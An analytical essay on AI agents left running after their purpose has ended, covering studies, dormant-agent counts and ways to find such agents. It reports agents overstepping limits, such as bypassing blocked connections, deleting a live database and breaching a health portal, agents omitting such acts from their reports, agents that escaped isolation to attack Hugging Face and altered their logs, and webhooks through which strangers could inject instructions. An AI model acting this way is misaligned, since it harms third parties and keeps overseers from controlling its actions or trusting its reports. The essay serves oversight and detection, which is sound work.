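An agent with an old instruction will eventually run into a moved page or a deleted file. Jha and colleagues simulated errors like these. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching one from a researcher's website, but the file was missing, the agent lacked permission, or the site refused repeated requests. The tests involved no attacker and no instructions to do anything improper.

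In 64.9 per cent of 2,000 runs with such errors, the agent committed at least one breach of safety, privacy or security that the researchers rated medium or severe. Some agents searched through unrelated files. Others wrote to strangers to ask for the missing data, or got around a restriction. In about half the cases, the agent left the behaviour out of its final report. Giving the models more time to reason didn't help.

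The errors seem to have been the cause. In 406 successful runs of the same kinds of task without an error, the researchers found one breach of medium severity and no severe ones. The 64.9 per cent includes false claims in the agent's report, so it doesn't mean that two agents in three did damage. A language model did the grading, although experts who checked a sample agreed with 89 per cent of its severity ratings. Most of the agents also had free access to the machine they ran on, and the researchers think many people set agents up this way.

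Nobody has repeated this with agents left unattended for a year. But moved pages and lapsed permissions accumulate over time, so a forgotten agent should encounter more of them than an agent set up last week. Even if the forgotten agent reports what it did, its owner is less likely to read the report.

One run in a small pilot study, with Claude Opus 4.8, closely resembles the case of the closed vending business. The agent tried to download a file that had never existed, found that something was blocking the connection, and stopped. The researchers had switched on a mode that keeps an agent going until it reaches its goal, so the software told it to continue. The agent then bypassed the block and saved the method in its memory for later runs. Its final answer mentioned the workaround but not the saved instructions. The Sonnet agent resisted hundreds of messages' worth of prompting, while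 the Opus agent gave in, but we can't tell from one run of each which response is typical.

### Do interfaces already limit the damage?

Desai and Riedl (2026) think that fears like Zittrain's overlook how agents act, as they explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, a law-review article first posted in 2025. To buy a book, an agent's runtime has to send a request to the seller's interface in the required format, with a valid account and a means of payment. The seller's system then requests approval from the bank, and either the seller or the bank can refuse.

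In one example, Marla, an absent-minded historian, asks an agent to buy any works that refer to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a book about flies for $24 million and tries to buy it. The card company declines the charge because it exceeds her credit limit, and the agent reports that the purchase failed. To catch smaller purchases, Marla could have set an alert for any charge over $250, and she could dispute a charge afterwards. Sellers can also block an AI company whose agents cause too many returns.

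This is convincing for a $24 million purchase. A seller will also stop some stale agents by accident when it changes the request format its interface accepts and nobody has updated the runtime.

A credential is a weaker safeguard. It shows that a request comes from Marla's account, but not that Marla still wants the book. She gave the agent her address, card number and login, and these stay valid after she has dropped the theory. If the agent buys a $40 book every month, the seller and the bank have no reason to object. Desai and Riedl mention a real purchase of about this size, a dozen eggs that OpenAI's Operator agent bought for $31.43. The agent was supposed to ask before any significant step, but it didn't consult the journalist who was trying it out. The card company did notify the journalist. Alerts and disputed charges protect people who read their statements, so they work better against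 one huge mistake than against small ones that look like ordinary spending.

The two older cases are also evidence against relying on interfaces. The exchanges accepted Knight's orders because they were correctly formatted and came from a broker authorized to trade. Nothing stopped Amazon's site from displaying a price of $23.7 million, though a buyer's credit limit would surely have blocked the sale.

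Desai and Riedl concede that an agent like OpenClaw, which can run any command on its owner's computer, escapes some of these barriers, but they answer that it would still have to prove its identity to other services. That requirement is a good safeguard against anonymous misuse, but it doesn't help much with a forgotten agent, because the owner willingly gave it her logins, and they keep working whether or not her permission has legally lapsed.

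The article's other safeguard is safety training, which makes most commercial models refuse to help with a bomb threat. But a request to view a flat is harmless in itself, so the training wouldn't make a model refuse it, even when nobody wants the viewing any more.

### Would the model notice?

A language model can check whether its work still makes sense, which Power Peg could not do. This is the best reason to expect a forgotten agent to behave better than forgotten code.

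An agent can recognise that its job is over only if it comes across the evidence. If the flat-hunter's agent reads only new listings and landlords' replies, the lease in her inbox never reaches the model. It also helps if the instruction includes a purpose. An agent told to find her a flat to move into by April can check that goal against the lease and the calendar. If it was told only to write to every landlord with a two-bedroom flat under a certain price, it has no such goal to check and can go on following the instruction correctly for ever.

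The conclusion has an effect only if the agent has permission to delete its own schedule, which OpenClaw can grant, or an owner who reads its messages. The Sonnet agent in *Vending-Bench* had neither, so the runtime called it again.

There is little evidence that models notice when a task is obsolete. The Gemini agent noticed a revealing date in an email it had seen before, but only after hundreds of prompts. The Opus agent stopped by itself at a blocked connection, but the software then made it continue. Jha and colleagues point to several benchmarks that test whether an agent will recognise impossible tasks and stop safely. However, impossible tasks can be recognised by the errors they produce, while obsolete tasks usually succeed. Neither *Vending-Bench* nor *Agent Meltdowns* gave an agent a task that still worked but that nobody wanted any more.

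A researcher could easily test this by putting a signed lease in the mailbox of a flat-hunting agent and counting the mornings on which it still wrote to landlords, first with permission to end its own schedule and then without. A current model that was shown the lease would probably recognize that the search was over, since these models are good at relating a document to a task. The agent is less likely to go looking for the lease, since the agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely took on work that nobody had asked for. If it did find the lease, it might well ask its owner whether it should stop, but she might not see the question because she hasn't opened their chat since March.

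## How many forgotten agents are there, and what have they done?

Nobody knows how many forgotten agents there are. The most direct evidence comes from Arrakis Security, a small security firm, which in 2026 counted companies' agents that were still enabled but had stopped running. Its count suggests dormant agents are common. The evidence that forgotten agents have hurt anyone is much weaker.

### A count of idle agents

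Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44 per cent had not run in 180 days.

Some agents run only once a quarter, but this can't explain most of the total. An agent that runs every 91 days spends the last 31 of them past the 60-day mark, so even if every agent in the sample had run quarterly, with runs spread evenly over the calendar, only about 34 per cent would have looked dormant on any given day. (Quarterly jobs tend to bunch together, so a check just before the end of a quarter would find more.) No quarterly agent that keeps to its schedule goes 180 days without a run. Yearly jobs, and agents that wait for something rare such as a system failure, could account for part of the 44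 per cent, though it would be odd for companies to have so many of them.

A dormant agent with no run in six months has done nothing in that time, apart from any small scripts that check for changes without calling the model. Arrakis therefore measured how many agents could still act, and its count gives very little information about what forgotten agents do.

The count also does not measure how many agents people have forgotten. It includes agents that somebody is keeping in reserve, and it misses forgotten agents that still run. The flat-hunter's agent, which writes to landlords every morning, would be among the 24 per cent that look healthy. The true share of forgotten agents could be lower or higher than 76 per cent.

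Arrakis also has a commercial interest in the result. CTech's *Former Palantir and Torq veterans raise $8 million Seed* describes an Israeli start-up of about 20 people whose product finds a company's AI agents, monitors them and can revoke their permissions. The more dormant agents a company thinks it has, the more reason it has to buy. The sample consists of Arrakis's own customers, which could bias the figures in either direction. Companies that pay for such a product probably have more agents than most, including more abandoned experiments, but they may be more careful about removing them. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, told Help Net Security that nobody removes an unused agent because "in most companies nobody owns it". That is plausible, but the count only measured when agents last ran, not who owned them.

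A second security company, Token Security, arrived at a similar figure by a different measure. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), the interviewer cites the company's finding that 65.4 per cent of "agentic chatbots" had never been used, although their credentials still worked. Presumably employees try out a new tool, connect it to the company's files and soon lose interest. Token's Itamar Apelblat thinks many organisations treat agents as "disposable productivity experiments". A chatbot normally does nothing until somebody writes to it, so an unused one is unlikely to cause trouble by itself, but its live credentials are still a risk.

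Companies were losing track of equipment long before they had AI agents. In 2015 Jonathan Koomey and Jon Taylor reported that about 30 per cent of the servers in a sample of some 4,000 had delivered no information or computing services for at least six months. Because of the similar time period, this should be compared with the 44 per cent of Arrakis's agents that had been idle for 180 days, not with the 76 per cent. If both numbers are roughly right, companies are worse at clearing up agents than servers, but not by a huge margin. This may be partly because an idle server uses electricity and takes up space, so somebody eventually has a reason to look for it, while an agent waiting for requests on a workplace platform costs almost nothing.

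A forgotten agent can also keep its access for a long time. Arrakis found that 19 per cent of agents used keys that never expire, written directly into their settings. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed credentials, found that 64 per cent of the working credentials it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). If they stop working at a steady rate, half will still work after more than five years. Most of these credentials probably have nothing to do with AI agents, and GitGuardian sells a remedy, but the figure makes it hard to rely on somebody routinely cancelling an old agent's keys. As the article's title suggests, people hesitate to cancel a key when they don't know what depends on it.

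The evidence above concerns companies, and agents that people run for themselves are even harder to count. *Agents of Chaos* reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening. But one person can register many agents, and a registration doesn't show that an agent ever ran again, so applying Arrakis's 76 per cent to that number would produce a meaningless total. Forecasts of agent numbers, such as those from the research firm Gartner, don't help much either, because they cover how many agents companies will deploy, while the number that companies lose track of depends on how well they remove agents they no longer use.

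### Could a stranger start one?

Someone outside the company could start about a quarter of the dormant agents in Arrakis's sample through an unsigned webhook, which doesn't check who sent a request. In some cases, anyone who knows the web address can start the agent. By Arrakis's figures, that would apply to about 190 of every 1,000 enabled agents.

What a stranger can make the agent do depends on how it handles the request. If the webhook only tells the agent to run, the stranger can make it repeat its ordinary job, which might mean sending last year's report again. If the runtime passes the request's contents to the model, the stranger can also include instructions, which the model may follow. The agent would then act with whatever credentials it still has. Some of the agents Arrakis examined also accepted the same request twice, so someone who had captured a genuine order to a purchasing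 agent could resend it and have the agent carry it out again.

Some agents in the sample could hand a task to a second agent, which used its own credentials and returned the result. An outsider who started the first agent might therefore obtain information that the first agent had no permission to read.

Across all the agents examined, 22.9 per cent had at least one unsecured trigger, close to the share of dormant agents with an unsigned webhook, so the weakness isn't limited to idle agents. An unexpected run by an agent in daily use might puzzle the person who relies on it, but nobody is waiting for a dormant agent's output.

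Arrakis counts marketing platforms, cloud storage and AI models themselves as sensitive services, so even an ordinary agent may connect to one. It found that 70 per cent of agents had such a connection, and that 99.4 per cent of those had no verified protection against data leaking through it. It also found at least one "exposure", a weakness that somebody could exploit, in 82 per cent of agents, and two or more distinct ones in about 38 per cent of the whole sample. Help Net Security reports no case of a stranger activating a dormant agent, or of a dormant agent causing harm.

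### How agents leave things running

Arrakis's figures come from a survey of settings, so they can't show how an agent comes to keep working after its purpose has ended. The fourth case study in *Agents of Chaos* is more useful for that. Two agents, Ash and Flux, seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. Someone who didn't own the agents made four attempts, all through the chat service Discord.

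The first attempt failed. The researcher asked Ash to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing changed. Ash found one such file, waited about three minutes, concluded that everything was stable, and stopped.

The second request was meant to trap Ash in a loop. The researcher asked it to write the time of its latest check into its heartbeat checklist and also to monitor that file for signs that it had gone stale, so every check would change the file being checked. Instead of looping, Ash wrote two small scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and started both in the background. It then reported "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. But it left the two scripts running and offered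 to build a version that could handle more files.

For the third attempt, the researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux about their recent projects. Flux saw its own messages in the channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code so the two could compare. Ash worked out what was going wrong but didn't intervene. After about six minutes, Flux sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation.

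On the fourth attempt, the researcher started the loop by telling each agent to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The researcher also gave them a first question, about how agents might coordinate. The agents soon began a project of their own, designing a coordination protocol and saving it as a reusable skill. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

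The two versions of *Agents of Chaos* give different lengths for this exchange. The version first posted in February 2026 reports that it lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and ended when the owner intervened. A later version on the project's website reports that it lasted about an hour on 8 February, and that the agents stopped it themselves by ending their scheduled jobs. The later version omits the token count and gives no reason for the change, but the change looks like a correction. Sixty thousand tokens over nine days is fewer than 7,000 a day, while a single OpenClaw heartbeat can use about 100,000 if the agent sends its full conversation history, so the total fits a short exchange better. Citing this case as proof that agents will talk to each other for nine days means relying on a figure that the researchers seem to have withdrawn.

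On either account the loop cost very little. At the $2 per million tokens assumed earlier for the year of heartbeats, 60,000 tokens cost 12 cents, which no owner would have noticed on a bill. The researchers could follow the test because they were running it, but even someone who is watching can mistake a prompted conversation for a loop, as the owner's earlier panic shows.

The background scripts are better evidence than the loop of how something gets forgotten, and both versions of the paper describe them the same way. A person makes a passing request, and the agent turns it into a process with no end, reports success and moves on. The two scripts are forgotten programs rather than forgotten agents, since they contain no language model. Flux's scheduled job is closer to a forgotten agent, because it existed to keep the agent listening for a conversation that would eventually end.

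The study found that the agents almost never scheduled work unless someone told them to. The fourth case study is consistent with this, because someone other than the owner had asked for monitoring or for an ongoing conversation. The agents chose a permanent way of doing what that person had probably meant as a temporary job. I therefore expect leftovers to come mostly from casual requests and only rarely from an agent's own plans, at least with models like those of early 2026.

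The fifth case study found a similar problem with storage. A researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each started a file about her that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. After the tenth, the mail server stopped working properly. The agents hadn't told their owner about the growing burden on storage.

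If the later version is right, the agents in the relay test could end their exchange because it depended on jobs they controlled. But an agent that recognises its work is over may be able to delete its own schedule and still be triggered by every incoming message. In a separate test, a researcher pressed Ash until it agreed to leave the chat server. According to the February version, Ash then said more than a dozen times that it was done responding but kept answering when somebody new addressed it, because it had no way to mute the channel.

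Other researchers have found similar loops. *Agents of Chaos* cites work by Cemri and colleagues, who found circular exchanges that used up tokens in seven systems for running several agents together. It also cites experiments in which instructions hidden in text that agents read drove them into endless loops more than 80 per cent of the time. Those experiments were deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often an unattended agent would get stuck by accident.

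### What the Wikipedia bots were really doing

Automated programs have been undoing each other's work on Wikipedia since long before language models, and the research on them shows why such activity should be interpreted carefully. *Even Good Bots Fight*, a 2017 study by Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues, examined Wikipedia's first ten years. On the English edition, it found that the average bot had undone another bot's edits 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor had undone another person's about three times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years. The study became popular evidence that simple programs, left alone together, can fall into long and pointless conflicts.

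Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker then looked at what the edits did and concluded that most were routine maintenance. Suppose editors rename an article, and a bot updates the old links to point to the new title. Years later the editors rename it again, and another bot updates the same links. This can be counted as one bot reversing another, although both edits were correct when they were made and harmed no one.

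Counts of dormant AI agents, exposures or messages exchanged are easy to collect and can look alarming until somebody examines individual cases. Geiger and Halfaker could examine them for Wikipedia's bots because Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit and expects people to get approval before they run a bot. Nobody outside a company can check its agents in the same way, so Arrakis's figures haven't had the kind of scrutiny that changed the conclusions about Wikipedia's bots.

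### Incidents with agents nobody was minding

Confirmed cases of an abandoned agent doing serious harm, or of someone taking one over, seem to be very rare, and there may be none on the public record. The well-known failures of 2025 and 2026 involved agents that people were using at the time.

At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, a coding agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was supposed to be doing routine work in a test environment. It ran into a credential that didn't match, tried to fix the problem and sent a deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway carried out the command immediately, although it delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours so that people could cancel them.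 Railway later recovered the data and extended the delay to commands sent by software.

Crane discovered the loss in time to act. If a forgotten agent had deleted something that people rarely look at, the 48 hours could easily have run out before anyone noticed. Such delays protect well against mistakes by agents in daily use, but much less well against mistakes by agents that nobody is monitoring.

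Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes a March 2026 incident at the company. An engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was partly wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, but said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question.

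Futurism also mentions at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business in 2025, after an AI coding tool made faulty changes. In another case it mentions, an OpenClaw agent nearly emptied the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta. Yue was watching the agent and telling it to stop, but it carried on, which suggests that an attentive owner is not always enough.

The largest incident of 2026 involved agents that were supposed to be under close observation. In July, during OpenAI's security tests, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Help Net Security discusses this incident alongside the Arrakis figures, so the two are easy to confuse. The attack is strong evidence that groups of capable agents can do damage outside their assigned task. But OpenAI was still using those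 agents in a current test, so the attack is not evidence about agents left running after their purpose has ended.

Confirmed cases may be lacking because most forgotten agents are dormant, as the Arrakis count suggests, and most of the rest send a few unwanted emails but cause no harm that anyone would report. I think this is probably true of the great majority.

However, incidents become public only if somebody was in a position to notice them. Crane knew which agent had deleted his database because he was using it, and he could ask it what it had done. An owner who has forgotten an agent won't connect it with a missing file or a strange payment. The company whose service the agent uses sees a valid login from a genuine customer. If a thief used an idle agent to copy a firm's records, investigators might well record the theft as a case of stolen credentials, without noting that an agent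 was involved.

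## How would the owner find out that one is still running?

An agent leaves traces in the systems that host its parts, so an owner who looks for one that is still running can usually find it. But an owner who has forgotten an agent has no reason to look, and no single kind of trace reveals every agent.

### The traces an agent leaves

| Trace | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Running programs and scheduled tasks | A runtime on this computer, or a timer that will start one | Any agent on a rented server or a workplace platform |
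| Requests to model providers | Something on this network uses a model, and at what times | Agents on other networks, and agents whose model runs on their own machine |
| Bills for each key | Steady spending that nobody can explain | Agents on a flat subscription or a shared key |
| Last use of each credential | Something logged in recently | Which program or person it was, if several have the same login |
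| Connected-app permissions | Which outside apps may enter an account | Agents that log in with a password, and whether an app still runs |
| Logs of tool actions | What the agent did, such as sending an email | Actions that no system records, and records that have expired |
| Inventory entries | Who owns the agent and what it is for | Every agent that nobody registered |

If the flat-hunter's agent runs on a rented server, calls a commercial model and writes from her own mailbox, it won't appear in her laptop's list of running programs. She would spot it fastest by looking in her sent mail for emails to landlords that she didn't write.

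The timing of requests often reveals a forgotten agent more clearly than the size of the bill. A person who uses a model for work sends requests in bursts and stops at night, while an agent on a half-hourly timer sends them every half hour through nights, weekends and public holidays. The owner needs a separate key for each agent to see this pattern, because requests on a shared key are mixed with everyone else's. Few large companies watch their AI spending that closely. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) found that 85 per cent of the 2,000 technology executives it surveyed could not fully see their AI spending in real time.

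The date a credential was last used is good evidence that something logged in, but not of who or what it was. Google lets its customers list the service accounts (accounts for programs instead of people) that have been idle for 90 days, according to IT Brew's *Boo! Beware the ghost admin!* That helps a company find dormant agents that have their own accounts, but it wouldn't help the flat-hunter, who opens the same mailbox every day. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* mentions a survey in which 68 per cent of organisations also couldn't accurately tell an agent's activity from a person's. Aembit, which sells access controls for software, commissioned the survey.

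An old date for the last successful login doesn't prove that an agent has stopped, either. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) quotes a network administrator whose company had a major outage because an agent was using an expired credential and "nobody knew about it until things broke". The company had almost no logs for non-human accounts, so finding the cause took a long time. An agent in this state keeps trying to log in, but the date of its last successful login doesn't change. The story comes from a single anonymous answer to a survey by 1Password, which sells credential-management software, but the mechanism is ordinary.

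Connected-app permissions can also mislead, because a permission may outlast the agent that used it. An entry on the connected-apps page shows that something could still access the account. The owner needs to see a recent login or action to know that something is still using that access.

Logs of actions are the best evidence of what an agent has been doing, provided that the agent can't change them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents behind the July 2026 attack put a good deal of work into altering the records of their own actions. A forgotten agent is unlikely to have a motive for that, but it may well tidy up its own files to save space. Records kept by the services it uses, such as the email company's list of sent messages, are therefore more reliable than the agent's own notes.

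### Checks for a home computer and its accounts

A private person can cover most of these traces in an evening:

1. Go through every computer that still gets switched on, including the old one in the spare room. Look at the running programs, the programs that start at login and the scheduled tasks. Windows shows these in Task Manager and Task Scheduler, and a Mac shows the first two in Activity Monitor and its login settings. An absent window proves nothing, since the runtime may be a background service.
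2. Open any agent software that turns up and read its list of jobs and triggers, including the disabled ones.
3. Sign in to each model provider and look at the use of each key by day. If the totals are hard to interpret, stop using the service for a day. Any use that appears on that day came from a program.
4. In each email, calendar, chat and shopping account, read the list of connected apps, the recent logins and the messages sent.
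5. Search card statements and old emails for receipts from hosting companies. Go back 13 months, because some servers renew once a year.

If the flat-hunter did only the first two checks, she would conclude that she had no agent. The third would show a small charge every morning, the fourth would show the letters, and the fifth would lead her to the server.

Most of the checks on this list would miss an agent that runs on a server somebody paid for years ago and uses a saved password and a model on the same machine. It would leave no recent receipt, no bill from a model provider and no connected-app entry. If it only read her mail, it would leave no sent messages either. The list of recent logins might still show a location she doesn't recognise, so it is worth checking.

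### How an organisation compares its records

Nobody in a company can remember every agent, so the search has to start from records. Staff can compare three lists. The first is the inventory of agents the company thinks it has. The second is every credential used recently, taken from the login system and the services the company pays for. The third is every machine that sends requests to model providers, taken from network logs. Anything that appears on one list but not on the others needs an explanation.

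If a credential is in use but the inventory has no matching agent, somebody may have built an agent without registering it, or the credential may belong to an ordinary script. Records of who created the credential and which machine uses it will often show which. Traffic to a model provider from a machine with no registered agent may come from an employee using a chatbot, and the timing of the traffic helps show whether it does. An inventory entry with no recent logins or traffic suggests that the agent is dormant or that somebody removed it without updating the record. The agent can also be working through a colleague's account, so staff should ask colleagues before deleting the entry.

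The list of credentials is probably the most valuable of the three. If an employee built an agent on an outside platform with a private account, the company's network never carries the agent's requests to the model. But the agent can't change the company's customer records without a credential for the system that holds them.

IBM recommends continuously running automated scans of a company's cloud systems and interfaces, because people keep creating new agents. Repeating the scans also helps find agents that rarely run. An agent that runs for a few minutes once every 91 days has only a one in 13 chance of appearing in a single week of network logs.

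Few companies seem ready to make the comparison. IBM, citing its Institute for Business Value, reports that only 18 per cent of organisations keep a current and complete inventory of their agents. In the institute's survey of technology executives, 70 per cent said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it. IBM sells software and consulting for managing agents, so it benefits when companies think they have lost control. The 18 per cent figure is still plausible, because many companies don't have a current and complete inventory of their laptops either.

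Salt Labs surveyed more than 380 security and technology staff in 2026. ITPro reports that 12.5 per cent could consistently trace an agent's complete path, from the first instruction through its tools to the result. More than six in ten thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what one agent had done the previous day. Only 17.5 per cent could automatically stop an agent that started behaving unexpectedly.

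Salt Labs belongs to Salt Security, which sells tools for these problems. In *The Era of Agentic Security is Here* (Schwake, 2026), the company's head of product marketing presented an earlier survey in which 48.9 per cent of organisations couldn't see traffic between machines, then advised readers to abandon older kinds of firewall. A respondent's guess about how long an investigation would take is also weaker evidence than a timed exercise.

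Even if the Salt figures are right, they don't measure how many companies could find a forgotten agent. A company that can't reconstruct an agent's whole path may still see that it logged in this morning, which is enough to show that it's still running. Automatic stopping would help less than it seems to, because it depends on the agent doing something unusual, and a forgotten agent that sends the same report every day does not.

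### How late OpenAI noticed its own agents

Actual dates from two incidents in 2026 show how long OpenAI took to find out what its own agents had done, even with plenty of money, expertise and logs. None of these agents was forgotten, because OpenAI was using them all for training or testing.

The attack on Hugging Face began in earnest on 8 July and peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, writing as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity involving identities, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Forlini adds that OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

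OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the evidence, and neither half identified the agents' owner until they were compared. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in the material they were examining, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

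In the other case the delay was much longer. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents the government released. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox.

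OpenAI found the breach only through a review of billions of old training and testing runs, which it started after the Hugging Face attack, according to its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The logs had held the evidence since June, but nobody had a reason to search them. Services Australia hadn't noticed the intrusion either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why.

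Even after the right log was found, it was unclear what the agent had done. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, its public account listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI has consistently said that it found no access to individual patients' records.

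A forgotten agent would be easier to find than these in one respect, because it does the same thing at the same times from the same account and isn't hidden among billions of other runs. But OpenAI looked because a victim had gone public. Most forgotten agents do nothing that would make anyone go public, so a company that waits for a complaint could wait for years.

### Why the date of the last run isn't enough

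Once a company has a list of its agents, it has to decide which of them people have forgotten. The easiest test is to flag every agent that hasn't run recently. AWS's *AGENTSUS03-BP04 Decommission unused agents and prevent agent sprawl*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends recording when each agent last ran and sending the inactive ones to their owners for review. It warns that some essential agents, such as those used for disaster recovery, look idle most of the time. It doesn't mention the opposite error, in which the test misses a forgotten agent because it still runs every half hour and looks like one of the busiest in the company.

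An example with 1,000 agents, a realistic number for a large company, shows how much this matters. Executives surveyed by the IBM Institute for Business Value expected to have 1,661 agents on average by 2027, 38 per cent more than at the time of the survey, which implies that they already had about 1,200.

Suppose people need 260 of the 1,000 agents. Of these, 160 run at least once a month, 60 run once a quarter on evenly spread dates, and 40 wait for emergencies that haven't happened lately. Nobody needs the other 740, of which 700 stopped running more than 60 days ago and 40 still run every half hour. These numbers are invented, and chosen so that 76 per cent of the agents have been idle for 60 days, as in the Arrakis count.

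The idle test flags every agent that hasn't run for 60 days. On any given day that includes about a third of the quarterly agents (20 of the 60), all 40 emergency agents and the 700 that have stopped. That makes 760 flags, 60 of them false alarms.

The test finds 700 of the 740 unneeded agents, or about 95 per cent, but the 40 it misses are the only unneeded agents that are doing anything. Together they run 1,920 times a day. Changing the limit wouldn't catch them. At 180 days, the quarterly agents would no longer cause false alarms, but the 40 would still pass. At one hour, the test would flag most of the company's agents and still miss the 40.

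A second test is to check when a person last used the agent's output or confirmed that somebody still needs it. Suppose the company flags any agent with no such date in the past 100 days, which leaves time for someone to read a quarterly report. Assume that this wrongly flags 5 per cent of the needed agents, because no system recorded the use and the owner overlooked a reminder, and that owners carelessly confirm 10 per cent of the agents that nobody needs.

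| Agents | Number | Idle for 60 days | No use or confirmation for 100 days | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed, run at least monthly | 160 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Needed, run quarterly | 60 | 20 | 3 | 22 |
| Needed, wait for emergencies | 40 | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Not needed, stopped | 700 | 700 | 630 | 700 |
| Not needed, run every half hour | 40 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| **All flags** | **1,000** | **760** | **679** | **806** |
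| **False alarms** | | **60** | **13** | **70** |
| **Unneeded agents missed** | | **40** | **74** | **4** |

On these assumptions, the second test misses 74 unneeded agents and the first, the idle test, misses 40. However, the idle test catches 70 of the 74 because they are dormant, so the two tests together miss only four.

The company can also use the two dates to decide where to start. In this example, 46 agents have run within the past 60 days even though no person has used or confirmed them in the past 100, and 36 of those are running for nobody. One employee could look into these 46 agents in a week, but might take months to reach them if working through all 806 flags in no particular order.

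The result depends heavily on how honestly people answer. Zittrain's point that users click yes to any prompt in their way also applies to owners. If they carelessly confirmed half of the unneeded agents instead of a tenth, 20 of the 40 still running would keep running. A question that takes a little thought, such as what the owner last did with the agent's output, should get better answers than a button marked "still needed".

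The company must also decide what counts as use. In April, landlords read and answer the letters from the flat-hunter's agent, but this doesn't count because the agent works for her and she doesn't look at them. An automatic rule that files a report in a folder doesn't count as use either. If one agent's output goes only to another agent, somebody has to follow the chain until it reaches a person who wants the result.

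Companies already have a similar practice for ordinary service accounts. Craig Birch of Cayosoft, which sells identity-management software, told IT Brew that each account should have an owner who regularly confirms that it is still needed, and a new owner when that person leaves. Erich Kron of KnowBe4, a security company, suggested disabling a doubtful account and waiting a few months to see what breaks before deleting it. This tests whether the account is needed when nobody knows, but a few months is too short to catch a job that runs once a year, and people may not miss an emergency agent until there is an emergency.

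### A registry with a staleness rule

A registry is an inventory that also controls what agents may do, and it can apply rules like these automatically. Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, built a small one on Amazon's platform for agents. Each agent is in one of five states: draft, approved, published, deprecated or retired. An agent moves forward only if it passes tests for qualities such as correctness, speed and harmlessness, and a person must approve its publication. Other agents can find and call an agent only after it is published.

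The staleness rule applies to published agents. Each record contains the date of the agent's last evaluation. If that date is more than seven days old, the registry marks the agent as stale and triggers a new evaluation. If the agent passes, its record gets a new date. If it fails, it becomes deprecated, and the registry can retire it after a grace period, once nothing depends on it.

Kang and Wang tried this with six human-resources agents, using three models deployed in two ways each. The initial evaluation gave each agent five prompts. No agent's evaluation went out of date during the trial, so Kang and Wang tested the staleness rule by changing the dates by hand, and the registry flagged the right agents. They worked through demotion and retirement only as a hypothetical case. They listed one agent as having passed the initial evaluation with a correctness score of 0.80, although their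 rule requires 0.90. They fairly describe the work as a validation of the design, not as statistical evidence.

The rule is cheap. Kang and Wang estimate that four evaluations a month cost $2.10 per agent, or about $2,100 a month for a company with 1,000 agents. But the evaluations test whether an agent still works well, not whether anyone still wants the work. The flat-hunter's agent writes polite, accurate letters, so it would pass every week and the registry would renew it indefinitely.

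Weekly evaluations can make forgotten agents harder to find, because the registry has to run an agent to evaluate it. Unless the logs separate evaluation runs from real ones, every published agent will appear to have run within the past week, and the idle test will stop finding anything.

Neither problem requires a new design. The record already has fields for several dates. A company could add one for the last time a person used the agent's output or confirmed that the agent was still needed, and a rule that demotes the agent when that date gets too old. AWS, which sells the registry that Kang and Wang used, already advises customers to record each agent's business purpose and owner. An owner who rereads the purpose can better judge whether it still applies.

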